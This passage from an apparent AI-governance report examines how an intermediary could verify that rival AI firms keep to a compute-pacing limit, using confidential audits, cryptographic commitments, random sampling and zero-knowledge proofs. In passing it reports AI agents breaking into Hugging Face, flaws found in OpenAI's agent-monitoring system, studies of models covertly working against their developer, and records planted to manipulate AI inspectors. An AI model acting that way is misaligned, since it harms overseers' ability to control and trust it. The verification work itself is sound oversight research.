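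The contract should list exactly what the intermediary may see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of AI models often get limited access, information and time. They note that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. When METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. That may be enough for reviewing an argument, but a company that picks the documents can leave some out. A compute intermediary would have to choose for itself which weeks of job logs to read and which engineers to interview, and hold those interviews without a manager present.

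METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) gives a good idea of how the intermediary could protect the records it stores. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its output. They refer to the model and its developer by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation. METR also warns its staff about easy mistakes, such as betting on prediction markets about subjects they have inside knowledge of, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. The intermediary could make the last mistake by telling a journalist that it had no concerns about Alder or Birch, because the journalist would then guess that it had some about Cedar.

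A different team would examine each firm and pass its conclusion to a small panel, so that almost nobody at the intermediary would see more than one firm's figures. The contracts would also bar people who had seen Cedar's records from working for Alder or Birch during a cooling-off period.

On a date fixed in advance, the intermediary would announce one of three findings for each firm: it stayed within the limit, it exceeded the limit, or the evidence was inconclusive. Without the third option, the intermediary would have to either clear a firm that withheld its logs or accuse it without proof. The intermediary should publish all the findings together, because if one firm's came out late, its rivals would suspect it had exceeded the limit.

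Cedar would see its draft finding and the reasons for it a few weeks earlier, and could try to correct it, for example by producing repair records for the 50 million chip-hours that Cedar had failed to explain. If Cedar still disagreed, an arbitrator chosen at the outset would examine the same records under the same duty of secrecy. Alder and Birch could not attend the arbitration, because they would see Cedar's figures in the evidence.

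Once the period for disputes had passed, the intermediary would destroy the records but keep its finding and any earlier figures needed to set future ceilings. It could also keep a commitment, a short cryptographic value that would reveal any change to a record if Cedar had to produce it again. A lawsuit can delay this destruction, because American law generally requires the parties to preserve relevant evidence. The defendants in Buist v. Anthropic would probably have to preserve records of any pacing agreement they signed now.

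### Copies, visits and sealed chips

If the intermediary takes copies of Cedar's records, it can work at its own pace, compare one half-year with another and repeat a calculation when somebody questions it. But thieves could then steal the records from the intermediary as well as from Cedar. According to METR's *Updates*, METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that held the research schedules of several frontier developers would attract more determined thieves.

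The records can instead stay with the firm while the intermediary visits. OpenAI tested this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site. They could read internal code and documents, but only on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, so supervised visits can turn up information that the host would rather not hear. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose any removals.

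Visits are often too short. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Checking compute should be easier, since ordinary software can add up job logs, but a person still needs time to decide whether Cedar labelled a job honestly. A sensible compromise would leave the detailed logs at Cedar and let the intermediary take away totals and its own notes.

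Custody of idle hardware is different because the intermediary holds chips rather than information. Cedar's ceiling is 100 million chip-hours below its earlier use. About 23,000 chips running around the clock for half a year would account for that difference. Cedar could switch off that many and let the intermediary seal them or lock them in a warehouse. Records reveal a breach after it has happened, but Cedar could not use these chips without first breaking a seal or asking for them back, and either would warn its rivals.

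The intermediary would also have little to leak. However, Cedar could still do its research on the machines that normally serve customers, and the seals would leave almost $700 million of its equipment idle and going out of date, assuming a price of $30,000 a chip.

### What the evaluators of 2026 can see

The most extensive arrangement of this kind began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three things they may not see: customers' data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

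Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Neither CNA nor Infobae mentions a right to delay publication. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. A middle tier of evaluators receives more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

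In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, each with its own task. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff can see | Its own findings, with narrow redactions |
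| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models, training data and test results, and approved staff, for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, with redactions |
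| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the models' inner workings | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company can also ask the assessors to delay publication, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

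In September Altman had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but many safety researchers said these terms fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper over time.

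The rules on talking to staff would seriously hamper anyone checking compute. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who had noticed an undeclared data centre would be very unlikely to come forward under that rule. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

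None of OpenAI's four assessments covers how the company divides its compute. It is less clear what METR can see at Anthropic. Compute is not among the three subjects closed to METR, so the six may well be able to see how much goes to research. Anthropic calls its compute commercially sensitive, which is one reason it shows such information to evaluators rather than the public. But METR's task is to assess risks, incidents and practices, and nobody has asked it to certify a figure. Adding that task would be a small change, since METR already reviews Anthropic's reports on how far AI is automating its research, though verifying a figure would mostly require different skills, closer to an accountant's.

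A finding on whether Cedar kept its compute limit would also avoid much of the argument over redactions. METR's risk reports rely on technical detail that Anthropic may want to remove, but a finding that Cedar kept its limit contains nothing to redact. The contract would only have to prevent Cedar from blocking or delaying the finding.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI described its assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary Accord in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), they have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal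 controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors will presumably apply are due. The commitment covers safety controls rather than compute, but it would place auditors in most of the companies that matter for a pacing agreement, and extending an existing audit is usually easier than negotiating a new one.

### Can the intermediary be independent?

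Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to independence. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Alder, Birch and Cedar would have less of this problem, because an intermediary that was lenient with Cedar would anger the other two firms that had appointed it. But all three might prefer a lenient intermediary if they had signed mainly to please the public. Giving an outside body, such as a university or a standards institute, a say in the appointment would help.

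Payment raises a similar difficulty. METR accepts no money from AI companies and relies on donations, although it uses substantial free access to their models. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so donors can evidently support a large evaluator. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in established industries. The three firms could pay a flat fee into a common fund before each half-year began, so that none could withhold payment after a bad result. A fee that rose with the amount of work would be fairer but would give rivals a clue to each firm's size.

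Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in grants recommended by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Birch might reasonably want to know about such a tie before accepting a verdict on a rival, although the tie does not show that METR favours Anthropic, and METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Goodfire has a commercial tie, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined.

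Anthropic bars its evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The intermediary could go further by disclosing every tie it has to any of the three firms and letting each firm object to particular staff. If that excluded most people who understand frontier AI, ordinary auditors could still count chips and check bills, while the remaining specialists judged how Cedar had classified its jobs.

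Developers worry about outside staff who change jobs. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may work for other companies. A cooling-off period helps, but California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from changing jobs. The intermediary could instead keep departing employees on its payroll for several months without access to new records, and their duty of confidentiality would continue after that. Compute totals for past periods lose value fairly quickly, so the greatest concern is the few employees who have seen plans for future training runs.

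The intermediary would also have to serve all three firms at once, which is already normal practice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and each approved what METR could disclose from its non-public information. If a compute intermediary gave firms the same right of approval, Cedar could suppress the finding against it.

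Using a single intermediary makes it more likely that all three firms face the same standards. But one theft could then expose all three firms' records, and a dishonest employee could pass plans between rivals. Separate teams reduce that risk. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. Separation does not protect the intermediary legally if the underlying agreement is unlawful, as the AC-Treuhand case showed.

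### Legal demands for the records

A promise of confidentiality does not override a legal order, and the FTC's investigation of AI companies has made this a practical concern. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 an official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI developers and "a prominent safety watchdog", named in the headline as METR. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a senior official also told Reuters that the inquiry included METR.

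In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, and the agency planned to send more to other organisations (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). METR might be one of those organisations, but the FTC has not confirmed that it has demanded evidence from METR.

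An intermediary would probably have to comply with a valid legal demand for the records it holds. In United States v. Arthur Young (1984), the Supreme Court refused to create a special protection that would keep a company auditor's working papers from the tax authorities. Private plaintiffs can also demand records from third parties, though a judge may refuse the demand or allow only the plaintiff's lawyers to see a trade secret.

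A court or agency could usually demand the original records from Cedar anyway, which limits the added danger. The new risks come from the intermediary's own notes and draft findings, and from having three rivals' figures conveniently in one place. The intermediary can reduce all of these risks by leaving records on the firms' premises and destroying its notes on a regular schedule. Its contract should also require it to warn Cedar of any demand, where the law allows, so that Cedar can object in court.

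Stronger protection would require legislation. American companies report confidential business figures to the Census Bureau, which may use them only for statistics. But in 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to obtain a paper company's own copies of its census reports, in a case involving St. Regis. Congress changed the law the next year to protect such copies. A similar rule for compute records would encourage firms to be candid, but officials investigating whether firms had used a pacing agreement to hide ordinary collusion would want an exception.

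### A private body, an agency or several bodies

A private intermediary can start as soon as the firms sign, and the firms can sue it if it leaks their data. But it depends on their consent, and it cannot compel Cedar to open an undeclared data centre to inspection.

Congress could give a government agency that power. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can be prosecuted, which is a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit. But governments have interests in AI companies besides verification. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also co-chairs an AI task force created by President Trump. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, so it might not want officials to hold its compute records unless the law barred investigators from seeing them. A foreign developer would probably be even more reluctant to join. As a compromise, an agency could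 license private intermediaries and inspect their methods without receiving the AI companies' figures.

Several bodies could also share the work. If each firm had a different intermediary, a single leak would expose only one firm's records, but the intermediaries might interpret the rules differently. For example, Alder's intermediary might count safety training as research while Cedar's did not. Another body could write common rules and occasionally recheck a sample of each intermediary's work.

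Dividing the work by subject can leave gaps. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three firms could assign the chip counts to one body, the cloud bills to another and the job logs to a third, so that no single body saw a firm's whole business. But the checks on Cedar depend on comparing these records, and whoever compared them would know Cedar's total.

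## Checking sealed records by random challenge

An intermediary that reads Cedar's records learns a great deal about Cedar's business, even if it tells no one. Cedar could instead keep the records and give the intermediary only a seal for each one. Later, the intermediary would pick some seals at random. An isolated computer inside Cedar's building would then open the matching records and report whether they support Cedar's claims, so nobody outside Cedar would read them.

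### Hashes and commitments

The seal relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

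A hash alone does not hide a predictable record. If Cedar hashed only the number 290,000,000, Birch could hash every plausible total until one matched. Cedar therefore combines each record with a long random number r, and sends the intermediary

C = H(record, r)

where H is the hash function and C is the commitment. To open it, Cedar produces the record and r, and anyone who has both can recompute C. Birch can no longer guess the record because it would also have to guess r. Cedar cannot swap in a different record later, because the hash would not match.

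Cedar can combine the commitments for all its jobs by hashing them in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and continuing until one short value remains. The hashes form a structure called a Merkle tree. Sending the final value each night would bind Cedar to every line of its job logs, so it doesn't have to send a separate commitment for each job. With half a million records, Cedar needs only 19 extra hashes to show that a particular record was among them.

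A commitment shows only that a record has not changed since Cedar committed to it. Cedar could commit to a false log from the start, but it would have to choose its lies before knowing which entries the intermediary would examine. Commitments are also little help in checking the first half of the year, which sets Cedar's ceiling, because it ended before anyone signed the agreement. For that period the intermediary still depends on cloud bills and other records that Cedar does not control.

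### From the network tap to the answer

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a complete system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The design is for rival states, so it assumes that Cedar might falsify its logs wholesale, and it collects evidence independently of them. Applied to Cedar, it would work as follows:

1. The intermediary installs network taps on the cables that connect a group of Cedar's machines to everything else. A tap copies the passing traffic, including requests and the model's answers, and hashes it in chunks. It is too simple a device to interpret what it copies.
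2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so Cedar and the intermediary receive the same signal. Cedar recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. Cedar stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the intermediary picks hashes at random and sends the list into the building over a one-way link.
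5. Cedar feeds the matching traffic into a secure evaluation environment, a group of computers with no connection to any outside network. It contains at least three sets of machines from different suppliers: one that Cedar trusts, one that the intermediary trusts and one that a third party trusts. Together they might fill only three server racks.
6. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, repeats the computation that Cedar says took place, and applies the agreed rule.
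7. If all the sets reach the same answer, it leaves the building in the agreed format, again with a copy for each side. When nothing is wrong, the answer can be as short as the list of hashes that the intermediary asked about.

If Cedar cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, Cedar may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so somebody has to investigate. If the sets of computers disagree, no answer comes out, and somebody has to investigate that too. A dishonest intermediary could cause disagreements on purpose and leak one bit of information each time, so the two sides agree in advance how many disagreements they will tolerate.

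Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Even an honest rerun can therefore give a slightly different result. Cankaya argues that exact reruns are possible if Cedar records the type of chip, the model's weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using software that wasn't optimised for speed. The method in *DiFR* (2025) tests statistically whether the claimed model could have produced the output, so it doesn't need an exact match.

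Even a perfect rerun would show only which model answered which request, not whether the request came from a customer or from one of Cedar's own research agents, whose work the three firms count as research. To find out, the evaluation environment would have to examine what the text was for. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors and points to a protocol in which the inspector can answer only true, false, unsure or error. However, Cedar might hide instructions to the inspector in the records, and it is not yet known whether such inspectors can resist this manipulation.

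### What each side has to trust

Cedar can check everything the intermediary's taps send, so it does not need to trust them. The intermediary does not need to trust Cedar's manifest either, because the evaluation environment tests it against hashes that Cedar cannot alter. Each side must still trust its own set of computers. If those computers are too slow for the reruns, they can send the work to fast, untrusted commercial chips while withholding the result Cedar claimed, so that a corrupted chip cannot just return that result.

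Both sides have to trust a few optical parts, such as the splitter that copies the signal. These contain no software, and either side can remove one and examine it in a laboratory. Both sides also depend on physical security. The taps are useless if Cedar has run another cable around them, and Cedar's secrets are exposed if someone carries a disk out of the evaluation environment. Cankaya therefore expects the system to need guards, cameras and surprise inspections for the foreseeable future.

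Stock exchanges and telephone companies already tap their own networks, so many of the components exist, but nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya calls the design a working draft and lists what is missing. A device that strips hidden messages out of network traffic has been built from a reprogrammed commercial switch, but not yet in the fixed hardware that the design requires. The cost depends largely on how much traffic crosses the boundary of an AI data centre, which researchers don't know. Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. No red team (testers who play the attacker) has tried to run undeclared work on a monitored cluster and get the results out.

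Training is also harder to monitor this way than inference. For inference, the taps can go around separate groups of a few hundred chips. In training, chips exchange far more data, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or sample its fastest internal links. The evaluation environment would also rerun only parts of a training job, so Cedar might design code or data to make the results misleading. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tests for that kind of deception among the unsolved research problems.

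### How many records to check

The intermediary can get by with surprisingly few checks. If a fraction f of the records is false and the intermediary checks k of them at random, the chance that it finds at least one false record is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the records are false, each random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^k. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks will find at least one false record about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks will find one about 26% of the time, and the intermediary needs 3,000 to reach 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, so a company a hundred times as large as Cedar would need about the same number of checks.

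Cedar declared 475 million chip-hours of customer service and finished 10 million below its research ceiling. To exceed the ceiling by passing off research as customer service, it would have had to mislabel more than 10 million chip-hours, about 2.1% of the service total. With 141 checks, the intermediary would have a 95% chance of catching this. If Cedar had mislabelled 50 million chip-hours, 27 checks would give the same chance.

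The formula assumes that every false chip-hour is equally likely to be picked. If the intermediary picked from a list of jobs, a huge false job would be as hard to find as a tiny one, even though it might contain the whole breach. The intermediary should therefore pick a random chip and a random hour, and open the record that covers them. Cedar must not be able to predict the choice, and the intermediary must not be able to steer the choice towards records it is curious about. Before Cedar makes its commitments, they could agree on a rule for making the choice from a public source of random numbers.

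The formula also assumes that opening a false record always exposes it. But a chip may have answered thousands of requests in an hour, some for real customers, and rerunning one of those would not expose the false record. If each check of a false record exposes it with probability d, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^k. With d = 0.5 and 1% of the records false (f = 0.01), 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%, and the intermediary needs 598 checks to reach 95%.

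A company that reports honestly can still fail a check because of a technical fault. If faults spoil one record in a thousand, 141 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 13% of the time. The three firms would therefore need a procedure for telling faults from lies, perhaps starting with a second sample from the same machines and period. Otherwise, a company that cheats could blame every failed check on a malfunction.

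None of this applies to undeclared compute, because the fraction f refers only to records Cedar has committed to. Cankaya assumes somebody has already located the relevant chips, so the design does not cover finding them.

### A shared building, or chips that vouch for themselves

Cankaya would put an evaluation environment inside each monitored data centre. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Each party's data centres would produce commitments to their data, and the party would later send that data, encrypted, to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The verifier could keep some tests secret, which would make it harder to prepare records that pass them.

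One building is easier to guard well than dozens, but using only one would concentrate the risk of theft, and the three firms would have to share the cost of a secure facility. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious work. They think parties might develop and install network hardware to make the commitments in as little as several months. Adding new verification features to AI chips would take several years.

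Some chips can already do part of this through attestation. The chip uses an internal key to sign a statement of which software the machine has loaded, and an outsider checks the signature against information from the manufacturer. If Cedar and the intermediary have agreed on a program that logs every job, attestation can show that Cedar was running it unmodified. The chip's confidential computing features keep the data hidden while the program runs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced joint research on using related techniques to protect model weights and customers' data, so developers have reasons besides pacing to adopt them.

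The weakness of attestation is that everyone has to trust the manufacturer. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The owner also has unlimited physical access to the machine, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's security promises for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. Three American firms that all buy from Nvidia might accept its word. They would have more trouble accepting Google's, because Google designs its own chips and would be vouching for itself.

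### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof could make the evaluation environment unnecessary. It is a file that lets a checker confirm that a known program, run on hidden data, produced a stated result. The checker learns nothing else about the data. For example, Cedar could prove that the model it had committed to produced a particular answer, without showing anyone the weights.

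Until recently these proofs were far too slow for large models. The zkLLM system of 2024 needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reported that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove that many, at about 110 tokens a second on one H100.

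The same month, in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) described a system that can prove longer texts but does not hide everything. The table compares the two systems, using figures from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 32 billion weights |
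| Longest text per proof | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing cost, compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 to 56 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the teams used different inference software as their baselines. Each of Sable's proofs also leaks a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them. At a few hundred checks a year, Cedar would take decades to reach that number, but Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

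Random sampling makes even a hundredfold overhead manageable. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about 45 minutes to produce 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each. Cankaya made a similar calculation with the much slower zkLLM for a fleet of 200,000 chips, the same size as Cedar's. If 100 chips only produced proofs, one day without a failure would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

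The more serious obstacle is that companies run a different version of the model from the one the proofs cover. Both systems prove a version that uses whole numbers, because proofs cannot easily handle the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers compared 192 replies from a conventionally run model with the whole-number version, and none matched its top choice at every token. To prove exactly what its customers received, Cedar would have to serve them with the whole-number version. In Solberg's main test, that version predicted text somewhat worse, with a perplexity 8.3% higher.

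FlashProve has other limits that matter for Cedar. According to Infobae, it does not hide the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the computer-checked mathematics and the working code all match. The company calls the software an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

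It is still hard to judge how much computation it would take to prove training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest, the measured parts of the work took about 131 seconds to prove for a 512-token check, and committing to the weights took about two minutes per billion. A frontier training run processes trillions of tokens, so Cedar could prove only a tiny sample of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, try to reduce the work by checking samples of a calculation rather than proving all of it. None of these methods can show whether a correctly executed job was research or customer service.

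### The nuclear information barrier

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem long before AI companies did. A radiation detector can help an inspector confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, because plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. But the full gamma-ray spectrum would also reveal secrets about the weapon's materials and design, which its owner will not show a foreign inspector.

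American laboratories therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The detector measures the full spectrum, a computer compares it with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a yes or a no. One system, CIVET, used simple hardware that both sides could inspect and software they would develop together. Another, TRIS, used custom electronics to analyse a compressed version of the spectrum. Cankaya cites both as precedents for the secure evaluation environment.

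The barrier creates a new problem because the owner fears that it secretly records the spectrum, while the inspector fears that it will give a positive result for any object. According to Cankaya, researchers worked for three decades on electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's design therefore gives each side its own computers and compares their outputs.

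Compute is harder to check than a warhead in one respect. The information barrier used for a warhead takes one kind of measurement and applies one fixed test, whereas an evaluation environment for compute has to rerun large AI models and may have to judge the purpose of a piece of text. This requires programmable machines, which have far more places to hide a flaw.

### Why more assurance exposes more information

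In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but an inspector sent to find out might also spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses this case to argue that agreements on AI will face the same conflict between verification and secrecy, and that better technology could make it worse.

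A party that fears spying restricts what the verifier may see. This leaves doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access, and more access increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because it is good at drawing conclusions from small pieces of information. Daley points out that a series of bare compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. A party must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data it hands over now.

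Raising the chance of catching Cedar from 95% to 99% would take 217 random checks instead of 141, but about 50% more records would pass through machines that Cedar did not build.

Cankaya proposes controlling what information comes out rather than limiting what the machines examine. The design fixes the format of each answer and has Cedar's own equipment retransmit the signal at randomised times, so the intermediary cannot hide a message in the timing. Daley calls a very similar requirement "filterability". The inspected party should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed, and independent testers should measure how much leaks when someone repeats the questions or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but not in a whole system under attack by a state.

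Even with measures such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can limit what a verifier learns, the parties still have to decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept. Daley recommends stating the remaining uncertainty openly and requiring tested evidence before anyone gets more access. Alder, Birch and Cedar could do this by writing the numbers into their contracts. If they agreed in advance on a 95% chance of detecting a breach of 10 million chip-hours, Birch could not later demand 99% because it disliked a result.

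The conflict is milder between firms than between states because the firms have an intermediary. In a treaty between two governments, the verifier may be the rival, which would receive a constant stream of hashes and could roughly infer from their volume how busy the machines are. The firm Birch, by contrast, would see only one finding about Cedar every six months.

### What rival firms could leave out

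Much of Cankaya's design guards against a government that can tamper with chips in the factory and order all its companies to lie. Three firms under one legal system could replace most of it with cheaper measures.

| Part of the design | Why rival states need it | What the three firms could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | A state could falsify every log | Commit to job logs each night, and ask cloud providers and electricity suppliers to commit to their own records |
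| Three independently built sets of computers | Either side could have planted flaws in the chips | Use one isolated computer that both Cedar and the intermediary inspect, with attestation if the chips support it |
| Shielding and jamming against hidden signals | Spies could send data out by radio or through power lines | Rely on ordinary data-centre security |
| Reruns of the selected jobs | Forged records could agree with one another | Rerun a few, and check the rest against customers' bills and interviews with engineers |
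| Permanent guards from several countries | Either side might tamper with the equipment | Make surprise visits |

Cedar would find it hard to exploit these shortcuts. To fake a job log convincingly, it would need help from engineers who could resign and report the deception, and it could be sued for fraud. Its cloud provider would also have to cooperate or fail to notice. Cedar would still need to guard the isolated computer well, because foreign spies would want the records as much as its rivals do.

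The firms should keep the nightly commitments, the random selection and the fixed format for answers, which are cheap and use mature technology. They would probably have to accept that checking records against bills and interviews catches fewer lies than an exact rerun. If this kind of check exposed only half of the false records examined, the intermediary would need 284 checks each half-year instead of 141 to have the same chance of catching Cedar.

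## Adding up figures without disclosing them

A separate finding for each firm is enough for Alder, Birch and Cedar to police one another. A government that wanted to know whether AI research was slowing would probably ask for more, such as the total compute the three firms used for it. A shared cap would also require a total. With so few firms, a total can reveal a great deal about individual firms, even without identifying any of them.

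### What a rival can subtract

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar used 40, 35 and 25 units of compute, and the intermediary publishes the total, 100. Alder subtracts its own 40 and learns that the other two used 60 between them. If only Alder and Birch had signed the agreement, the total would be 75 and each would learn the other's exact figure.

A third firm gives protection only while nobody else knows its figure. If Birch and Cedar shared their figures, they could subtract them from the total and get Alder's 40 exactly. An adviser or cloud provider that knew both figures could do the same without the firms colluding. Even a rough estimate of one firm's figure narrows the range for another's. If Alder already believes that Cedar used between 20 and 30 units, it can work out from the total that Birch used between 30 and 40.

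### The rules that statistical offices use

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish, say, the turnover of mining companies in a region with only a few mines. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, a guide for such offices, set out the usual tests. Let X be the total, and let x₁ and x₂ be the largest and second-largest contributions. An office withholds the total if it fails whichever test the office has chosen:

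- **Minimum frequency:** fewer than a set number of firms contribute, usually three.
- **Dominance:** the few largest firms supply too much of the total. For the two largest, the office withholds it if x₁ + x₂ > (k/100) × X.
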